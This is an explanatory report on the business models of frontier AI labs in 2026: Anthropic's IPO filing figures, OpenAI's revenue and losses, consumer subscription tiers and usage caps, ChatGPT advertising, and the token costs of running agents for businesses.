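# How frontier AI labs make money and pay for computing power

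## What does a frontier AI lab earn and spend?

A frontier AI lab is a company that builds general-purpose AI models at or near the limit of current capabilities. OpenAI and Anthropic are stand-alone labs. Others belong to larger companies. Google DeepMind is part of Google, xAI is part of the rocket company SpaceX, and Meta has its own lab. Labs sell chatbot subscriptions, advertising, and pay-per-use access to their models. Their largest cost is compute, the computing power needed to build and run models. The stand-alone labs rent most of their compute, and their contracts for future years far exceed their current sales. Anthropic had revenue of $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026. Its purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for compute, came to about $895 billion, according to Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*.

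### From donations to the stock market

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit funded by donations. Large models soon cost more to build than donors would give, so in 2019 OpenAI set up a for-profit arm and raised $1 billion from Microsoft, which also supplied its cloud computing. Former OpenAI researchers led by Dario and Daniela Amodei founded Anthropic in 2021. Its first funding round, led by the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, raised $124 million for research, according to *Anthropic*, a company profile by the market research firm Sacra. Google and Amazon later invested in Anthropic and sold it computing power.

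OpenAI released ChatGPT as a free service in November 2022. In February 2023 it began charging $20 a month for a better version, the first paid chatbot to reach a mass market. Anthropic's sales came later and grew faster, from $4.6 billion in 2025 to more than seven times that in the first nine months of 2026. Investors valued the company at $61.5 billion in March 2025 and at $965 billion in May 2026.

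Anthropic then went public. On 17 November 2026, Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) gave an expected price of $70 to $78 a share. A company files an S-1 with the US Securities and Exchange Commission before it sells shares to the public. The amendment also described Anthropic as a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' financial interests. A day later, Anthropic (2026) set the price at $83, and trading on the Nasdaq exchange was due to start the next morning. When the sale closed on 20 November, Anthropic (2026) reported that 1.127 billion shares had been sold in total.

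### Training, inference and tokens

To train a model, engineers run huge quantities of text and other data through thousands of chips, often for months, and adjust the model until it performs well. Inference is running the finished model to answer users' requests. Training costs a lab the same whether a thousand people or a billion use the model, but the cost of inference rises with every request.

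Labs measure use in tokens, the small units of text that a model reads or writes. In autumn 2026, according to Sacra, Anthropic charged $4 per million tokens read and $20 per million written for its model Opus 5.5. A request in which the model reads 10,000 tokens and writes 1,000 therefore costs the customer six cents. Anthropic makes money on that request if the chips, electricity and cloud fees behind it cost less than six cents.

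### Anthropic's accounts in 2026

Anthropic spends much less on serving tokens than its customers pay for them. In the first half of 2026 it had revenue of $16.3 billion, about fourteen times as much as a year earlier. Serving tokens to customers cost $2.4 billion, according to the filing as reported by Kahn (2026) in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*. That left a margin of about 85%, the same figure Palazzolo gives in *Why Anthropic's 85% Margin Is a Reality Check for Skeptics*. The margin was much smaller a year earlier. Serving costs rose only 135% over the year, which implies that in the first half of 2025 Anthropic spent roughly $1.0 billion to serve customers who paid it $1.16 billion.

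Anthropic nonetheless made an operating loss of $693 million in the first half of 2026. An operating profit or loss is revenue minus all the costs of running the business, before interest, tax and changes in the value of financial instruments. Apart from the cost of serving customers, Anthropic spent $9.7 billion on research and development and about $4.9 billion on everything else, including sales and administration. For every $100 of sales, it spent just under $15 on serving customers, just under $60 on research and development and $30 on the rest, and so lost about $4. The loss came from spending that Anthropic would have faced with or without one more sale. That sale would have narrowed the loss, because it would have brought in far more than it cost.

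The $9.7 billion that Kahn describes as computing and infrastructure for future models is probably Anthropic's whole research and development budget, including salaries. It cannot all be compute and infrastructure, because Anthropic's expense for those in the same six months was $8.945 billion for all purposes, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). Even if all $2.4 billion of the serving cost was compute, at least $6.5 billion, nearly three quarters of the compute bill, went on something other than answering paying customers.

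So the serving cost excludes the cost of training the current model and its successors, failed experiments, and researchers' pay. It may also exclude the cost of serving free users, since companies have some latitude about where to book it. Zitron (2026) reported in *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion* that OpenAI's 2025 accounts put $527 million of charges from Microsoft under sales and marketing. Some of that may be compute for free users.

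The operating loss is probably a better guide to the business than the 85% margin, because it counts research as a running cost. Anthropic would already be very profitable if it could stop training new models. But Sacra observes that many companies buy from both Anthropic and OpenAI, and after each release move work to whichever has the better model for a task. A lab that shut down its research would therefore probably keep its margin for a few months and then lose customers.

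It need not grow as fast as sales, though, and when it grows more slowly, a lab can make a profit. That happened in the second quarter of 2026, when Anthropic's revenue more than doubled and it made an operating profit of $974 million. In the third quarter, revenue rose another 47%, to $16.96 billion, but the company returned to an operating loss, of $567 million.

Anthropic gave two main causes in its filing, which Rijo quotes. The first was compute rented at short notice, at much higher prices than under its multi-year contracts. Anthropic spent $5.0 billion on this in the quarter, about half of its compute expense. The second was a donation-matching programme, which brought $2.0 billion of non-cash charges. These lower reported profit although no money leaves the company at that point. Without them, Anthropic would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion. The short-term compute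 is harder to adjust for, because the $5.0 billion is the full price of that capacity, not just the premium for renting it at short notice, so subtracting all of it would overstate profit.

The quarterly figures below come from *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Sacra, Rijo and Tully, 2026). First-quarter compute expense and operating result are the half-year totals minus the second-quarter figures.

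| Quarter of 2026 | Revenue | Compute and infrastructure expense | Revenue per dollar of compute | Operating result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First | $4.7 billion | $3.4 billion | 1.4 | –$1.7 billion |
| Second | $11.6 billion | $5.6 billion | 2.08 | +$1.0 billion |
| Third | $17.0 billion | $9.9 billion | 1.72 | –$0.6 billion |

The fourth column shows what Anthropic calls "compute efficiency", which is revenue divided by compute and infrastructure expense. In the last quarter of 2025 the ratio was below 0.7, so Anthropic took in less than 70 cents for each dollar it spent on compute and infrastructure.

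The ratio leaves out salaries, marketing and every other cost except compute, so it can be above 1 without the lab making a profit, as happened in the third quarter. Sacra points out that the compute figure includes spending beyond serving customers, so the ratio is not a margin on sales either. Anthropic could raise it by cancelling a training run, and it will fall when a lab prepares a much larger model, before that model has earned anything. Price cuts also lower the ratio, and Anthropic estimated that they reduced its revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters. Adding that back raises the third-quarter ratio only from 1.72 to about 1.78, so most of the drop from 2.08 must have come from the cost and quantity of compute.

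Cash flow, the money that enters and leaves the company, was stronger than profit. Anthropic's operations brought in $6.6 billion more cash than they used in the first nine months of 2026, partly because pay in shares and the donation charges reduce profit without using cash. Tully found that capital spending, meaning money spent on long-lived assets such as buildings and machines, was also low, at $482 million in the first half. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, calls the company profitable based on its cash flow, and notes that it had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion on hand. That seems fair as a description of the past, but it is weaker evidence about the years ahead, when far larger compute bills fall due.

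The filing also shows a net loss of $104 billion for the nine months. About $94 billion of that comes from changes in the accounting value of convertible notes (loans that can turn into shares) and similar instruments. The operating loss and cash flow exclude these changes.

### OpenAI's revenue and losses

OpenAI is still private, so most of what outsiders know about its finances comes from reporters who have seen documents or spoken to investors. Its revenue reached $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up almost half from $6.7 billion in the second. The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter* attributes the rise to demand for newer models and enterprise products. The adjusted operating loss also grew, from $10.1 billion to $10.9 billion, according to Dina (2026), in *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*. Including pay in shares,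 the operating loss was about $13.5 billion, according to a Financial Times figure cited in Dina (2026), in *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says ‘enterprise run rate doubled’*. OpenAI lost about $1.35 for each dollar of revenue in the quarter, while Anthropic lost about three cents.

OpenAI's audited accounts for 2025, which Zitron obtained and the Financial Times verified, show revenue of $13.07 billion, up from $3.7 billion in 2024, and an operating loss of $20.92 billion, up from $8.78 billion. For every $100 of sales in 2025, OpenAI spent $57 on the cost of revenue, $147 on research and development, $44 on sales and marketing, and $12 on administration. Like Anthropic, it took in more from its sales than they cost to serve, but its gross margin of 43% was about half of what Anthropic reached in the first half of 2026. Charges from Microsoft came to $17.2 billion, half of OpenAI's total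 costs, and $10.6 billion of that was counted as research and development.

Anthropic's losses are narrower than OpenAI's because its revenue has grown even faster than its spending on compute. *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* estimates that this spending rose from $433 million in all of 2023 to nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, growing about fourfold a year compared with threefold at OpenAI.

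Part of the revenue gap, however, comes from different accounting. When a customer buys Anthropic's models through a cloud company, Anthropic counts the full sale as revenue, while OpenAI counts only its own share of some partner sales. This makes Anthropic's revenue look larger relative to OpenAI's than it would if both companies used the same rule. It can't explain the difference in losses, because Anthropic records the partner's cut as a cost, which cancels out the extra revenue.

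Both companies also quote an annualized run rate, which is recent revenue scaled up to twelve months. If a company grew during the year, its latest run rate will be higher than its sales for that year. OpenAI's run rate was about $50 billion at the end of September 2026 and still about $50 billion at the end of November, by which time results were below the company's own projections, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026). OpenAI expects actual revenue of only $35 billion for 2026 because its sales were lower earlier in the year. They were about $5.7 billion in the first quarter, $6.7 billion in the second and $10 billion in the third, and a fourth quarter at the November pace would add $12.5 billion, for a total of about $35 billion.

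OpenAI became known for a consumer product, but its president said in November 2026 that most of its revenue now comes from enterprise sales (Landymore, 2026, *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses*). ChatGPT began carrying advertising in February, and by August the ads were bringing in $1 billion a year, a small amount compared with the $50 billion total. Anthropic instead breaks down its revenue by how customers pay. In the first nine months of 2026, 79% came from usage-based charges and 21% from subscriptions.

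OpenAI expects to burn $45 billion in 2026 and another $40 billion in 2027, meaning that it will pay out that much more than it takes in. According to Mowshowitz's figures, Anthropic had used up a total of roughly $10 billion of the money it raised by the time of its listing. A company that burns cash has to replace it by selling shares (equity) or borrowing (debt). It doesn't have to repay shareholders, but they gain a claim on future profits and often a vote. It must repay debt with interest on fixed dates, whether or not its sales hold up. OpenAI has relied on equity and was trying in early December to close a $20 billion round that valued it at $1.25 trillion. Like Anthropic, it also plans to borrow, but it has no credit rating from the major agencies, which leads lenders to charge more.

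### Labs inside larger companies

Google and Meta earn most of their money from advertising, and SpaceX built its business on rocket launches and satellite internet. A lab inside such a company can lose money for years without raising any from outside investors, as long as the parent's management is willing to fund it. Google's lab also trains and runs its models on Google's own chips and in its own data centres, which can make inference cheaper. Outsiders learn less about these labs' finances, since a parent can include the cost of a model in the cost of the search engine or social network that uses it. The parent's other income is not always enough to pay for AI. Google announced plans in mid-2026 to raise $80 billion for its AI build-out, according to Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch*. At SpaceX, the AI business itself produced the company's first profit since going public, according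 to Parekh (2026), in *Anthropic’s $750 Billion Compute Bill, SpaceX’s AI Profit*. Anthropic, a rival lab, has committed to buy compute from that business.

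## How do labs make money from consumers?

Most people who use a chatbot pay nothing for it. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google sell monthly subscriptions to people who want more than the free version, and OpenAI also sells ads that it shows to people on its free and cheapest plans.

### What the plans cost

The three companies charge about $20 a month for a standard plan and $100 or more for a plan for heavy users. The table gives US monthly prices in early December 2026, from Lindy's *ChatGPT pricing* (2026), AI Toolbox's *Claude Pricing* (2026) and Google's *Get more out of Gemini*.

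| Level | ChatGPT (OpenAI) | Claude (Anthropic) | Gemini (Google) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Free | $0, with ads | $0 | $0 |
| Low-cost | Go, $8, with ads | none | Plus, $4.99 |
| Standard | Plus, $20 | Pro, $20 | Pro, $19.99 |
| Premium | Pro, $100, $200 or $500 | Max, $100; Ultra, $200 | Ultra, $99.99 or $199.99 |

ChatGPT's Free and Go users can send unlimited text messages to GPT-5.6 Luna, which is not one of OpenAI's best models. In April 2026 the free plan allowed only ten messages every five hours, according to Fritz AI's *ChatGPT Pricing in 2026* (2026). 数码速览's *ChatGPT付费用户5000万多吗* (2026) reported that OpenAI lifted the limit on text chat on 10 August. That made Go less attractive. In January, OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Go* had advertised ten times as many messages, file uploads and images as on the free plan, but free users no longer need Go to send more text messages.

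Plus subscribers get stronger models, including GPT-6 Astra, and see no ads. The Pro plans also allow more use of ChatGPT Work and of Codex, OpenAI's programming agent. An agent is a model that carries out multi-step tasks by itself. Only the $500 plan includes Ultrafast, a high-speed mode for two of the best models, according to OpenAI's *About ChatGPT Pro tiers*.

Anthropic limits how much subscribers can use its models over five hours and over a week. In Anthropic's plan table, Max subscribers get five times Pro's allowance on both limits. Ultra subscribers get ten times Pro's weekly allowance and have no five-hour limit once Anthropic has verified their account. Max costs five times as much as Pro and Ultra ten times as much, so heavy users get no discount on their weekly allowance. Max and Ultra subscribers can use half of their weekly allowance on Fable, Anthropic's strongest model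 line, while Pro subscribers have to buy extra credits for access to it.

Google's Plus plan allows twice as much usage as the free plan, and Pro allows four times as much as the free plan. The two Ultra plans allow five and twenty times as much as Pro, and the larger costs twice as much as the smaller. Google also includes products that the stand-alone labs can't match. Pro comes with five terabytes of storage and a basic YouTube Premium subscription, and Ultra with at least twenty terabytes and a YouTube family plan. Someone who would have bought those anyway gets the AI for very little. The bundling also makes it hard to tell how much of the fee Google earns from AI.

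Anthropic and Google both advertise the usage limits on their paid plans as multiples of another plan's limit rather than as a number of messages. A customer can see that Anthropic's Max plan allows five times as much use as Pro, but can't easily tell whether Pro allows less than it did a month ago.

### How many people pay

On 2 December 2026, OpenAI told reporters that ChatGPT had passed 100 million paying subscribers. ChatGPT has about 1.2 billion weekly users, and Faisal (2026) calculated in *ChatGPT Passes 100 Million Paying Subscribers as OpenAI Rolls Out Dots Worldwide* that roughly one in twelve pays.

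The December total of 100 million isn't directly comparable with the 50 million that OpenAI announced in February, because the February figure covered only consumers and the December figure also includes business plans (Kowalski, 2026, *ChatGPT Passes 100 Million Paid Plans*). OpenAI separately reported over 9 million paying business users in February, according to Goodwin in Search Engine Land. Adding them gives about 59 million payers, or 6.6% of 900 million weekly users. On that basis, the number of payers grew by about 70% in nine months, and their share of all users rose to 8.3%. These comparisons are approximate because OpenAI has not said how the 100 million divides between individuals and business seats, or whether it includes education accounts.

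About 5% of ChatGPT's weekly users, some 35 million people, paid for Plus or Pro in July 2025, according to Reuters' *OpenAI projects 220 million paying ChatGPT users by 2030, The Information Reports* (2025). At the time, OpenAI projected that 8.5% would pay by 2030. It has nearly reached that share already if business customers are included. Revenue has probably grown more slowly than the number of paying users, though, because a Go subscriber paying $8 counts the same as a Pro subscriber paying $500. OpenAI also adjusts Go's price to local markets.

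Neither Anthropic nor Google appears to publish a comparable count, but Anthropic's accounts give a rough upper limit for its own. Subscriptions brought in 21% of its $33.2 billion of revenue in the first nine months of 2026, or about $775 million a month. If every subscriber paid $20 a month, that would be an average of about 39 million subscribers. The real number must be well below that if many of them pay for Max or Ultra.

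Labs publish even less about how many subscribers leave, even though cancellations greatly affect how much a subscriber is worth. If 5% of subscribers to a $20 monthly plan cancel each month, the average subscriber stays for 20 months and pays $400. If 10% cancel, the average subscriber stays for 10 months and pays $200. OpenAI does not offer annual billing for Plus, according to *What is ChatGPT Plus?*, so every subscriber can leave within a month. Anthropic has offered a lower price to Pro customers who pay for a year in advance, which delays some cancellations.

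The closest thing to public evidence on cancellations is a Deutsche Bank analysis of ChatGPT subscriptions in Europe, reported in Fortune in October 2025 (Edwards, 2025). The analysts found that subscriptions had stopped growing, although more Europeans were paying for ChatGPT than for Disney Plus. A flat total can mean that few people are joining, or that many join and just as many leave. ChatGPT has since added tens of millions of paying customers worldwide, so the finding is weak evidence about cancellations today. Discounts will also make future figures harder to interpret. Google offered up to 50% off some AI plans for Black Friday, and some of those customers may leave when the full price returns.

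### Why a flat fee is risky

Subscribers pay a flat monthly fee, but every answer costs the lab money, and some answers cost thousands of times as much as others. Suppose an agent running on Opus 5.5 reads five million tokens and writes half a million during a long programming task. At the prices Anthropic charges developers, that comes to $30 before discounts. If Anthropic's own cost is about 15% of the price, as its margin for the first half of 2026 suggests, the task costs the company $4.50. Five such tasks in a month would cost it $22.50, more than a $20 subscription brings in.

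A $20 plan can still make money if most subscribers use it lightly. The invented example below shows how much profit depends on the mix of light and heavy users. It divides a lab's subscribers into three groups by how much each person costs the lab per month.

| Group | Monthly cost per user | Share of users at first | Adds to average cost | Share of users later | Adds to average cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
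| Light | $3 | 80% | $2.40 | 75% | $2.25 |
| Moderate | $20 | 15% | $3.00 | 15% | $3.00 |
| Heavy | $150 | 5% | $7.50 | 10% | $15.00 |
| All | | 100% | $12.90 | 100% | $20.25 |

At first the average subscriber costs the lab $12.90, leaving it $7.10 of each $20 subscription. The heaviest 5% of users account for 58% of the cost. Then 5% of subscribers go from light to heavy use, perhaps because they have started using agents. The other 95% use the plan as before, but the average cost rises to $20.25 and the lab loses 25 cents per subscriber.

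Raising the price may increase the loss. Suppose the lab raises it to $25 and a third of the light users cancel because they weren't getting much out of the plan. Of every hundred subscribers, 75 remain. They pay $1,875 and cost $1,950, so the loss grows from $25 to $75. Economists call this adverse selection, because the subscribers who cost the least are the most likely to leave.

Falling costs could make the plan profitable again. If the lab halved the cost of every answer, the later mix of users would cost about $10 each. But that holds only if people don't use the cheaper model more, and labs keep adding features that encourage them to. In December OpenAI extended Dots, an always-on agent, to Plus subscribers worldwide. Plus subscribers can also use their allowance in other companies' tools by signing in with a ChatGPT account. Both features let people use allowance they might otherwise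 have left unused.

### Caps, credits and dearer plans

Labs have kept the flat fee and limited what it buys. In the example, a cap that limited the cost of serving each heavy user to $60 would lower the average cost per subscriber from $20.25 to $11.25, for a profit of $8.75 per subscriber. The lab could make the same profit without a cap by persuading half of the heavy users to move to a $200 plan, as long as serving them cost no more than before.

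A cap works well only if it tracks what each request costs the lab. Until May 2026, Google counted prompts per day, so a one-line question used as much of the allowance as a request to analyse a thousand-page document. It then switched to limits based on consumption, according to The Decoder's *Google overhauls its AI subscriptions at I/O 2026* (2026). Usage now depends on the complexity of the prompt, the features used and the length of the chat. The allowance refreshes every five hours until the user reaches a weekly limit. The five-hour limit prevents a burst of demand from one user, and the weekly limit caps what that user can cost Google.

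Subscribers who reach a usage limit can often buy credits to continue. They then pay a flat fee for ordinary use and pay for any extra use by the amount, which is closer to how businesses pay. OpenAI sells credits for Codex, ChatGPT Work and its add-ins for Word, Excel and PowerPoint, but not for every ChatGPT feature. It also charges more for speed. Fast mode uses up the subscription's allowance at 2.5 times the normal rate, and Ultrafast at eight times. After the allowance runs out, Ultrafast costs six times the standard rate in credits.

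Some features are only available on more expensive plans. ChatGPT subscribers need a Pro plan to talk to Dots by text message, according to 송 (2026), *챗GPT 유료 구독자 1억 명 넘었지만…Dots 문자 대화는 프로 요금제 전용*. Google's $19.99 plan doesn't include its best model, Gemini 4 Carbon, in the Gemini app, though subscribers can use it in Google Search.

Labs have also loosened some limits and cut some prices. On 6 May Anthropic doubled the five-hour limits for Claude Code, its programming agent, and stopped slowing it down for Pro and Max subscribers at busy times, according to Zenken's *Claude Usage Limits Explained* (2026). Google cut the price of its top plan from $250 to $200 in May and has since cut its Plus plan from $7.99 to $4.99.

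On 29 September OpenAI announced a lower allowance for the $200 Pro plan at the same price. An earlier version of OpenAI's *About ChatGPT Pro tiers* said the change reflected "our increasingly efficient models" and would apply to existing subscribers from 29 October. By November OpenAI had reversed the cut by doubling the lower allowance to match the old one. It had also doubled the allowances for Codex and Work on the $100 and $500 plans. Competition was probably a reason, since a programmer who pays $200 a month for Codex can switch to Claude Code for the same price.

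Fritz AI reported in April that Nick Turley, OpenAI's head of product, had suggested unlimited plans might disappear, comparing them to "unlimited electricity". But in August OpenAI made text chat unlimited for free users. That is consistent with Turley's comment if answers from a small model have become cheap enough. By then OpenAI could also place an ad under the answers, which gave it another reason to want free users to send more messages.

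### How ChatGPT advertising works

OpenAI announced plans to show ads in ChatGPT in *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* in January 2026, and began testing them in the United States on 9 February. According to OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT*, people on the Free and Go plans may see ads, while people on the Plus, Pro, Business, Enterprise and Edu plans do not. OpenAI shows no ads to accounts it identifies as belonging to someone under 18. It identifies these accounts partly by the user's stated age and partly with a model that predicts age from signals such as the times of day when a person uses ChatGPT and the topics they discuss, though these methods will presumably miss some teenagers.

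Ads in ChatGPT appear below the answer and are labeled as advertising. Each has the advertiser's name and logo, a headline, a line or two of text and a picture. OpenAI is also testing ads that appear while ChatGPT generates an image and disappear when the image is ready. Free users can turn ads off without paying, but then they get fewer messages and lose some tools, such as image generation. Go subscribers, who pay $8 a month, don't have that option. To avoid ads, they have to upgrade to Plus or return to Free and turn ads off.

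OpenAI's system starts with the conversation when choosing an ad. Someone who asks for help buying a mattress may see an ad for one, according to Help Net Security's *Free ChatGPT users get ads picked from whatever they just asked about*. The system may also use the person's rough location and device. Advertisers can add "context hints", short descriptions of the conversations in which their product would be relevant. Unlike the keywords that companies buy on a search engine, a hint doesn't guarantee that the ad will appear in any particular conversation. If the user has turned on personalisation, the system can also use past chats, ChatGPT's memory of the user and the ads the user has clicked or hidden.

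When several ads fit, OpenAI holds what its guide for advertisers, *Ads in ChatGPT: The Basics*, calls a "relevance-weighted, second-price auction". The guide doesn't give the formula, but such auctions usually multiply each bid by a relevance score. Suppose a mattress shop bids $3 per click and has a relevance score of 0.8, while a bank bids $5 with a score of 0.4. The shop wins by 2.4 to 2.0. It pays only as much as it needed to beat the bank, which is 2.0 divided by 0.8, or $2.50 per click. The weighting lets a more relevant ad win against a higher bid, and the second-price rule means the shop loses nothing by bidding what a click is worth to it.

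Advertisers can pay for views or clicks. OpenAI recommends a starting bid of $3 to $5 per click. Advertisers can also ask the system to look for likely buyers, but with click billing they still pay for clicks, not purchases.

At first OpenAI sold ads directly to a small group of companies and required each to spend at least $50,000. In May it dropped the minimum and opened Ads Manager, a website where US businesses could set up their own campaigns, according to *OpenAI launches Ads Manager for ChatGPT* (2026). At the same time, OpenAI began letting advertisers pay by the click, according to its *New ways to buy ChatGPT ads*. Axios' *OpenAI launches self-serve ad platform* (2026) reported that businesses could also buy ads through large agencies such as WPP and Omnicom or through advertising technology companies such as Criteo.

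OpenAI has published rules for its advertising. It promises that ads will not influence ChatGPT's answers and that the advertising system runs separately from the chat model. It also promises not to place ads near conversations about health, mental health or politics, and it accepts no political advertising. Finally, it promises not to design ChatGPT to maximise the time people spend on it, and to always offer a way to avoid ads.

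The promise about answers rules out companies paying to have ChatGPT recommend their products. It is harder for outsiders to check whether advertising income will, over time, affect how OpenAI trains the model. OpenAI also sets the rules itself and can change them. When it launched the test, it left open the possibility of showing ads on more of its paid plans, according to *ChatGPT Shows Ads*, published by DeepLearning.AI.

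OpenAI promises not to sell conversations or show them to advertisers, who receive only totals such as the number of views and clicks. But its own system uses the conversation to pick the ad. A user who turns off personalisation still gets ads based on the current chat. OpenAI doesn't initially offer personalised ads in the European Economic Area or Switzerland.

Clicking an ad can also reveal to the advertiser what a user was discussing, even though OpenAI doesn't share the conversation. For example, an estate agent could aim a campaign at conversations about selling a house and add a tag to the ad's link, which OpenAI allows. The agent could then infer that anyone who arrives at its website through that link has probably just been discussing a sale.

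### How much advertising brings in

On 31 August, OpenAI announced in *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) that ads had reached an annualized run rate of $1 billion less than 200 days after launch. EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026) quotes Friar, OpenAI's chief financial officer, as saying that the run rate was $2 billion before the holiday shopping season. After Cyber Monday (30 November), she put it at $3 billion.

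The $3 billion run rate is not a good guide to the business because it is based on Cyber Monday, one of the busiest days of the year for online shops and the companies that sell them advertising. It works out to about $8 million a day, compared with $5.5 million at the pre-holiday pace. The pre-holiday run rate of $2 billion is the safer figure until January's figures are available.

OpenAI had aimed for $2.5 billion of advertising revenue in 2026 and $100 billion by 2030, according to *OpenAI launches Ads Manager for ChatGPT*. It will almost certainly miss the 2026 target. A generous estimate for the year is about $1.3 billion, which assumes an annual rate of $1 billion from the ads' launch through August, $2 billion from then until Cyber Monday, and $3 billion for the rest of the year.

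The growth is still fast, and OpenAI has invited comparison with the early years of Google and Facebook. In *Comparing OpenAI’s Ad Platform to Early Google and Facebook Growth*, Battelle (2026), who wrote a history of Google's rise, thinks OpenAI is hoping to repeat that rise but is not in the same position. In Battelle's account, ambitious start-ups now aim for a billion dollars of revenue, as they once aimed for a billion-dollar valuation. OpenAI also had around 900 million weekly users when it showed its first ad, a head start that neither Google nor Facebook had, so reaching $1 billion required only about a dollar per user per year.

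Advertising still brings in little per user. About 1.1 billion of ChatGPT's weekly users don't pay. Dividing $2 billion in ad revenue among them gives about $1.80 each per year, or $2.70 at the Cyber Monday rate. At $4 a click, $1.80 a year is about one click every two years. A Plus subscriber pays $240 a year, as much as advertising brings in from about 130 free users. The average for people who see ads is somewhat higher, because OpenAI doesn't show ads to minors, people who opt out, or users in countries where it hasn't launched them.

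OpenAI would gain about $2.6 billion a year if 1% of its free users subscribed to Plus, more than it was earning from all its ads before the holidays. The gap in profit is smaller, because Plus subscribers use more expensive models, while an ad adds little to the cost of an answer OpenAI would have given anyway. Ads also bring in money from people who would never subscribe, including many in countries where $20 is a large part of a monthly wage.

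It is unclear whether ads cover the cost of the free service. Sacra puts OpenAI's total inference costs, for free users, subscribers and businesses, at $8.4 billion in 2025 and a projected $14.1 billion in 2026. Advertising at $2 billion a year would pay for about a seventh of the 2026 bill. That would cover the free service only if free users, who make up more than 90% of all users, accounted for no more than a seventh of the computing.

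To meet its 2030 target of $100 billion in advertising revenue, OpenAI would need about $42 a year from each user who doesn't subscribe, more than twenty times the present amount. This assumes that it also reaches its projected 2.6 billion weekly users, including 220 million subscribers. It would have to show more ads, get people to click on them far more often, or charge more for each one, which advertisers will pay only if the ads produce sales.

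MediaPost's *ChatGPT Ads Reaches $1B* (2026) reports that a few days before OpenAI announced that ChatGPT ads had reached $1 billion, advertising agencies were complaining on LinkedIn that they saw no results from them. LinkedIn posts are weak evidence, and the agencies' experience may reflect a young product with poor measurement tools. The number of advertisers still rose from 20,000 in late August to more than 100,000 in October, when OpenAI was selling ads in 83 countries, according to The Information's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 More Countries*.

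That growth is inconclusive, because a company that spends a few hundred dollars on an experiment counts as an advertiser. Revenue per advertiser has fallen from about $50,000 a year at the August rate to $20,000 or less at the pre-holiday rate. Early customers may not have cut their spending, since the average would be expected to fall as small businesses joined a service that once required $50,000 up front. OpenAI has not released figures on how many advertisers renew their campaigns, which would be more useful.

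### Shopping commissions

A lab could also take a commission when someone buys a product inside its chatbot. *ChatGPT Shows Ads* lists e-commerce among OpenAI's intended sources of revenue, along with subscriptions, advertising and metered access. At a hypothetical commission of 2%, a $100 purchase would bring in $2, more than OpenAI earns in a year from showing ads to the average free user.

AI checkout accounted for less than 1% of payments on Black Friday 2026, according to 송. That figure leaves out people who ask a chatbot what to buy and then pay on the shop's own website. OpenAI earns no checkout commission on those sales, but it does get paid if the shopper reached the website by clicking on an ad. There seem to be no public figures for the commissions OpenAI charges merchants or for its income from them.

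## How do businesses pay for AI?

Businesses mostly pay for AI according to how much they use. A company that builds a model into its own software connects to it through an API, an interface that lets one program send requests to another, and the lab charges for every token. Companies also buy subscriptions for their employees, and some large customers get lower prices by promising to spend a minimum amount.

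### What an agent's work costs

Labs charge separately for input tokens, which the model reads, and output tokens, which it writes. Anthropic charges five times as much for output as for input. A model can read many tokens at once but writes them one at a time, so each output token takes more chip time than an input token.

Agents use far more input tokens than output tokens. The model keeps no memory between requests, so the agent's software must resend the whole record of the task with every request. Suppose a programmer asks an agent to fix a bug, and the first request contains 20,000 tokens of instructions and code. The agent makes 60 requests. Each time, the model writes 500 tokens and a tool, such as a file search or a test run, returns another 1,500, so the next request is 2,000 tokens longer. By the end, the model has written 30,000 tokens and read 4.74 million, of which only 138,000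 were new.

Labs offer a discount on this repeated text through prompt caching, which stores the results of processing the earlier text and reuses them for the next request. In 2025 Anthropic charged a tenth of the normal input price for reading stored text and a quarter more than the normal price for storing it. The table applies those terms to the token prices that Sacra lists for autumn 2026.

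| Model | Input, per million tokens | Output, per million tokens | Bug fix without caching | Bug fix with caching |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sonnet 5.5 | $2 | $10 | $9.78 | $1.57 |
| Opus 5.5 | $4 | $20 | $19.56 | $3.13 |
| Fable 5.1 | $10 | $50 | $48.90 | $7.83 |

A company can run an agent on its own computers or pay Anthropic to host it. Anthropic's hosting service, Claude Managed Agents, adds 8 cents for each hour the agent is active, which is very little compared with the cost of the tokens.

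Businesses can also get a discount for work that can wait. In 2025 Anthropic charged half price for "batch" jobs, which it could run at any time within a day. Batch jobs don't work for an agent that needs each answer before it can take the next step, but they suit a shop that wants to sort a million customer reviews. If each review has 200 tokens and the model writes a ten-token label for each, the job costs $500 on Sonnet 5.5, or $250 as a batch.

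The cost of a task depends on the price per token and on how many tokens the model uses, which varies between models. Anthropic claims that Opus 5.5 costs customers about 40% less per task than Opus 5 (Rijo, 2026, *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says*). If that is right, a customer that switches would have to run about two thirds more tasks for Anthropic to earn the same amount from that customer.

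### Seats and minimum spending

Companies can also buy Claude by the seat, meaning one subscription per employee. With annual billing, a standard seat on Anthropic's Team plan costs $20 a month and a premium seat costs $100. Both include a usage allowance, as consumer plans do.

A company that signs up online for Anthropic's enterprise seats pays $20 a month per employee, with a minimum of 20 employees. It also pays for the employees' usage at the same token prices as developers. This moves the risk of heavy use from Anthropic to the customer, whose bill can jump when employees start using agents.

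Businesses pay less than $75 a month on average for each AI user who doesn't write code, according to Rijo. A programmer who ran the bug fix above on Opus 5.5 ten times every working day would cost about $660 a month.

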